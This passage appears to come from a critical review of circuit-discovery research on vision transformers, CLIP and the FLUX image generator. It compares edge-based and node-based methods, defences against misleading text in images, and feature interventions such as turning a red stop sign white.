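| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

These results use the strength at which attack success had fallen by 90 per cent, so the size of that fall is less informative than the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points for large text, but by 7.2 for text along the border.

The choice of edges did matter. Steering the same number of random edges reduced attacks much less. Steering only edges outside the circuit didn't reduce attacks until the model's performance had badly deteriorated, and strong steering of those edges up to the middle layers made attacks more successful.

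These controls show that the circuit identifies good places to intervene, but they don't show that its connections are right. The steering formula changes a sender's output and has no term for the receiver. Żukowska and colleagues describe the intervention as limited to edges in the circuit, but changing a sender's output would alter what every receiver gets from it, including receivers on edges the search had removed. Source-level scoring of language-model circuits has the same weakness. To test the edges, the team could compare steering only the selected edges with steering every edge from the same senders.

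In another experiment, the team used RoCOCO, a benchmark that inserts words for weapons and other dangers into captions. Given a harmless image, a model should choose the right caption over the altered ones. The team steered CLIP's image vectors using circuits for three kinds of weapon.

| Circuit | Altered captions retrieved | Same number of random edges |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.68% | – |
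| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

Steering random edges produced about two fifths of the improvement, so part of the effect comes from steering almost any edges, and the rest is specific to the weapon circuits. Steering the weapon circuits also raised the rate at which the model put the right caption first, from 40.4 per cent to between 42.0 and 43.5 per cent, and steering random edges raised it almost as much.

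### Eight attention heads

A shorter list of parts can also protect CLIP from being misled by text in images. *Dyslexify* added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much attention each head gave the text when writing to the class token, the vector that CLIP uses for its answer. If a head gives 60 per cent of its attention to image patches, including 45 per cent of its total attention to the ones with text, it scores 0.45/0.60, or 0.75.

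The team tested heads in order from the highest score down, and switched off each one if doing so made the model more accurate on photographs with misleading words. They stopped if accuracy on ordinary photographs would drop by 1 percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement. In the ViT-B version of OpenCLIP, this selected 8 of 144 heads.

Switching off these heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words from 46.9 to 66.8 per cent, and on ordinary photographs from 74.4 to 75.0 per cent. Shifting the selected heads' attention from the image to the class token itself reduced the influence of the written words, and the reverse shift increased it.

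Żukowska and colleagues cite *Dyslexify* but don't compare their defence with it, though the published figures allow a rough comparison. In the Vi-CD study, large words lowered the model's accuracy by 22.3 points, and steering recovered 15.3 of them, or 69 per cent. In the *Dyslexify* study, the words lowered accuracy by 27.4 points, and switching off eight heads recovered 19.9, or 73 per cent. The studies used different classes and attacks, so the small difference means little. But nothing in these figures suggests that the defence needed a list of edges.

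*Dyslexify* sets to zero only what each selected head writes to the class token and leaves what the head writes to the image patches unchanged. This is closer to cutting a connection than to removing a head, so *Dyslexify* isn't a purely node-level intervention either. Leaving the output to the patches unchanged also limits the protection, because systems that pass the patch vectors to a language model can still receive the text. Vi-CD steers the patches as well, which might be an advantage in such systems, but Żukowska and colleagues didn't test one.

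Both defences have simpler alternatives. *Dyslexify* tested using a separate program to find and blur text before the image reached CLIP. In all five models, this worked better than switching off heads. Under attack, ViT-G was 79.6 per cent accurate with blurring and 68.8 per cent accurate with heads switched off. Switching off heads adds no computation for each image, but it makes the model much worse at reading. On one word-recognition test, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent.

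### Choosing features by their connections

In an earlier study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues used edges to decide which nodes belong in a circuit. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The circuits' nodes are the learned features, averaged over all positions in the image, and the edges join features in neighbouring layers.

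They estimate the importance of an edge from feature *u* to feature *d* by multiplying three numbers:

importance = (*u* − *u*′) × (change in *d* per unit of *u*) × (change in class score per unit of *d*)

Here *u*′ is the feature's median value across the dataset. If *u* is 2 above its median, each unit of *u* raises *d* by 0.5, and each unit of *d* raises the class score by 3, the edge has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

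The search starts in the last layer with the features that affect the class score most. In each earlier layer, it keeps the features with the strongest edges to those it has already chosen. An ordinary node-based search ranks features by their total effect instead, including effects that pass through features outside the circuit. In a made-up example for a picture of a dog, the two searches disagree:

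| Feature | Effect through chosen features | Effect through other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grass | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A search by total effect would keep grass, while a search by edges would keep fur because fur contributes more to the features already in the circuit.

Kim and colleagues tested both approaches on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Their faithfulness score combines results for circuits of many sizes and caps each result at 100 per cent, so overshooting the model does not raise the score further.

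| How the search chose features | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| By total effect | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| By edges to chosen features | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| By edges, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Using edges improved faithfulness in all three models, but by only 1.5 percentage points in CLIP. Correcting the gradients helped much more, adding 20 to 30 points. The attention and normalisation steps in a transformer can distort gradients, and the correction removes or rescales the paths responsible. Kim and colleagues don't report a search by total effect with corrected gradients, so it is unclear how much edges would add once the gradients are accurate.

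Their results also suggest that some of Vi-CD's tenfold advantage might come from distorted gradients in vision transformers. EAP and EAP-IG both depend on gradients, and Żukowska and colleagues don't report correcting them. A corrected version of EAP-IG would be a fairer comparison.

Kim and colleagues use edges to choose nodes, but their tests intervene on nodes. To measure faithfulness, they set features outside the circuit to their median values and kept all the connections among the rest. They also ablated the chosen features in one layer and measured how much the values of the chosen features in later layers fell. On this "causality" measure, choosing by edges raised the ViT score only from 46.9 to 48.6 per cent, and correcting the gradients raised it to 54.5. The test shows that groups of features affect each other, but it doesn't confirm any single edge.

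Kim and colleagues also reimplemented Rajaram and colleagues' method, which scores links by their effect on the next layer. Its circuits did slightly better on the causality measure for ViT, at 57.2 per cent, but reached only 56.3 per cent faithfulness. A feature can have a strong effect on the next layer but little effect on the final answer, so a link's score should reflect its effect on the answer.

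### From green to Granny Smith

The method can produce diagrams small enough to read. To explain why ViT recognised a Granny Smith apple, Kim and colleagues kept three features per layer. Most of those in the early layers respond to green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, and one for round fruit in layer 8. Layer 9 has a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths. It seems to combine colour and shape, and it leads to the classification.

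Many of the strong edges in this diagram join features that point in nearly the same direction in neighbouring layers, so the residual stream may just be carrying the same information forward. The more interesting edges are those where several features combine into a new one, such as the step from layer 8 to layer 9 that produces the Granny Smith feature. But Kim and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder's error seems to play a significant part in this step, so the diagram may leave out part of how the model computes the new feature.

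Their curve circuit fits earlier research better. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, which feeds a curve detector in the next layer. Curve and line detectors then combine into a feature for the upper half of a curve. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues had found similar steps in InceptionV1, a network with a very different design. This similarity is some of the more detailed support for the claim that different networks learn similar circuits. However, the edges come from gradients, so the diagram doesn't show how the attention heads and MLP blocks carry out each step. It also averages over positions, whereas the grids of weights in InceptionV1 show where each piece of a curve has to be.

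The diagrams can also help correct a model. In the circuit for a freight car, one of the three main features in layer 9 responded to graffiti, which often appears on freight cars but doesn't define them. Kim and colleagues found a misleading feature of this kind in each of seven classes and ablated it. The model became better at telling real examples from images that contained only the misleading object. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. Using a circuit from a single image worked nearly as well as a method that analyses each class's entire training set, which scored 0.917.

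### Was Vi-CD first?

Żukowska and colleagues say they introduce "edge-based circuit discovery in vision transformers for the first time". That claim is too broad. A 2025 NeurIPS conference study by Kim and colleagues, which they don't cite, had already represented a vision transformer as a graph, scored its edges and used the scores to find circuits.

The narrower claim that Vi-CD's selection of individual edges is new compared with the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues is more plausible. Their circuits are sets of features, and their tests leave every connection among those features in place. Vi-CD keeps or removes each edge between heads and MLP blocks individually, then tests the circuit with clean values on only the edges it kept. Hamblin and colleagues had already selected individual connections in convolutional networks in 2022.

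### A white stop sign

Another way to test the value of connections is to choose the same number of features with and without using them, then compare the results. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) did this in *DifFRACT* with FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into a picture over four steps, guided by a written prompt. They trained transcoders for its MLP blocks and built attribution graphs much like those for language models. In its earlier blocks, the model processes text and image separately but attention passes information between them, so the graphs can show how a word affects part of the picture.

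When someone asks for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. The graph for a "red" feature on the image side suggested that this happens because features on the words "stop sign" associate the object with red and outweigh the features for "white". The team tried to correct this by multiplying the red feature's activation by −80, which reverses its effect and makes it far stronger than normal. This produced the requested colour in fewer than half of the pictures. When they also did this to three text features from the graph, at least 26 out of 30 pictures had the right colour for each of three prompts.

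Changing four features might work better than changing one, regardless of how the other three are chosen. Mazur and colleagues therefore kept the red feature and compared several ways of choosing the other three. They used eight prompts with 30 random starting points each, giving 240 pictures per method. A person labelled the pictures without knowing which method produced them.

| How the team chose the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
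|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most different from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph did only slightly better than co-activation, which selects features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one. It produced the requested colour 5.4 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects. However, when an AI model labelled the same pictures, this gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

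The graph destroyed the object in about 33 of the 240 pictures, and 30 of those came from one prompt, a blue strawberry on a white plate. With only eight prompts, one unusual object can change the result a lot. The comparison also gave the graph some advantages. The team picked the graph's three features by hand, while the other methods followed fixed rules, and those features had already worked on three of the eight prompts.

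Mazur and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other image generators, using an AI model to label the pictures. They counted only cases where the original model had drawn the usual colour.

| Generator | Requested colour (graph, co-activation) | Object destroyed (graph, co-activation) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[dev] | 81.9%, 62.7% | 7.2%, 31.3% |
| SD3.5-medium | 65.7%, 41.4% | 33.3%, 57.6% |

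The advantage was much larger here, so the first result is less likely to have been luck. Together, the comparisons suggest that researchers can choose features more precisely using connections than using co-activation, at least for this problem.

### What activation alone misses

Connections can also lead researchers to features they might not otherwise consider. In the graph for a baseball bat, some influential features responded to words such as "glove" and "batter" rather than to the bat itself. Suppressing five of these turned the bat into a plain stick in 87.5 per cent of pictures, according to human labels. Suppressing five features for the bat did so in only 27.1 per cent, and more often replaced or removed the object. The AI labeller found plain sticks much less often, in 37.5 per cent of pictures, but it too found them more often with the features from the graph.

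Another graph contained a feature for the word "dog" that inhibited features for cats. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed only the dog features on prompts asking for a dog, a cat appeared in one of 36 pictures. When they reversed only the inhibiting feature, no cat appeared. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 per cent of pictures. A list of features that are active for cats wouldn't include the inhibiting feature. But the joint test used different strengths from the separate tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate that feature's contribution.

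The graphs also suggested when an intervention should work. Text accounted for 89.9 per cent of the influence in the graphs at the first of the four steps, but only 5.4 per cent at the last. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, while doing so during the last two never removed it. This matches what researchers already knew, that prompts matter most in the early steps.

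These explanations are still partial. On average, the features in a simplified graph accounted for 46 per cent of the input to an image-side feature, and errors accounted for another 30 per cent. Each graph also explains only one feature at one step and leaves out the later blocks that finish the image. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the interventions change nodes, so they are stronger evidence for the choice of features than for any particular edge.

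A feature can represent something without having much effect on the picture. When someone asks for a room without a cat, the model usually draws the cat anyway. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature for emptiness that responded to "without", so the model seemed to register the negation. But when they amplified this feature and related ones, the cat was absent from only 12.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 8.75 per cent without any intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed it from all 80 pictures. Changing nodes was enough to establish that the information about emptiness was present but had little effect, and the team didn't need to cut any edges.
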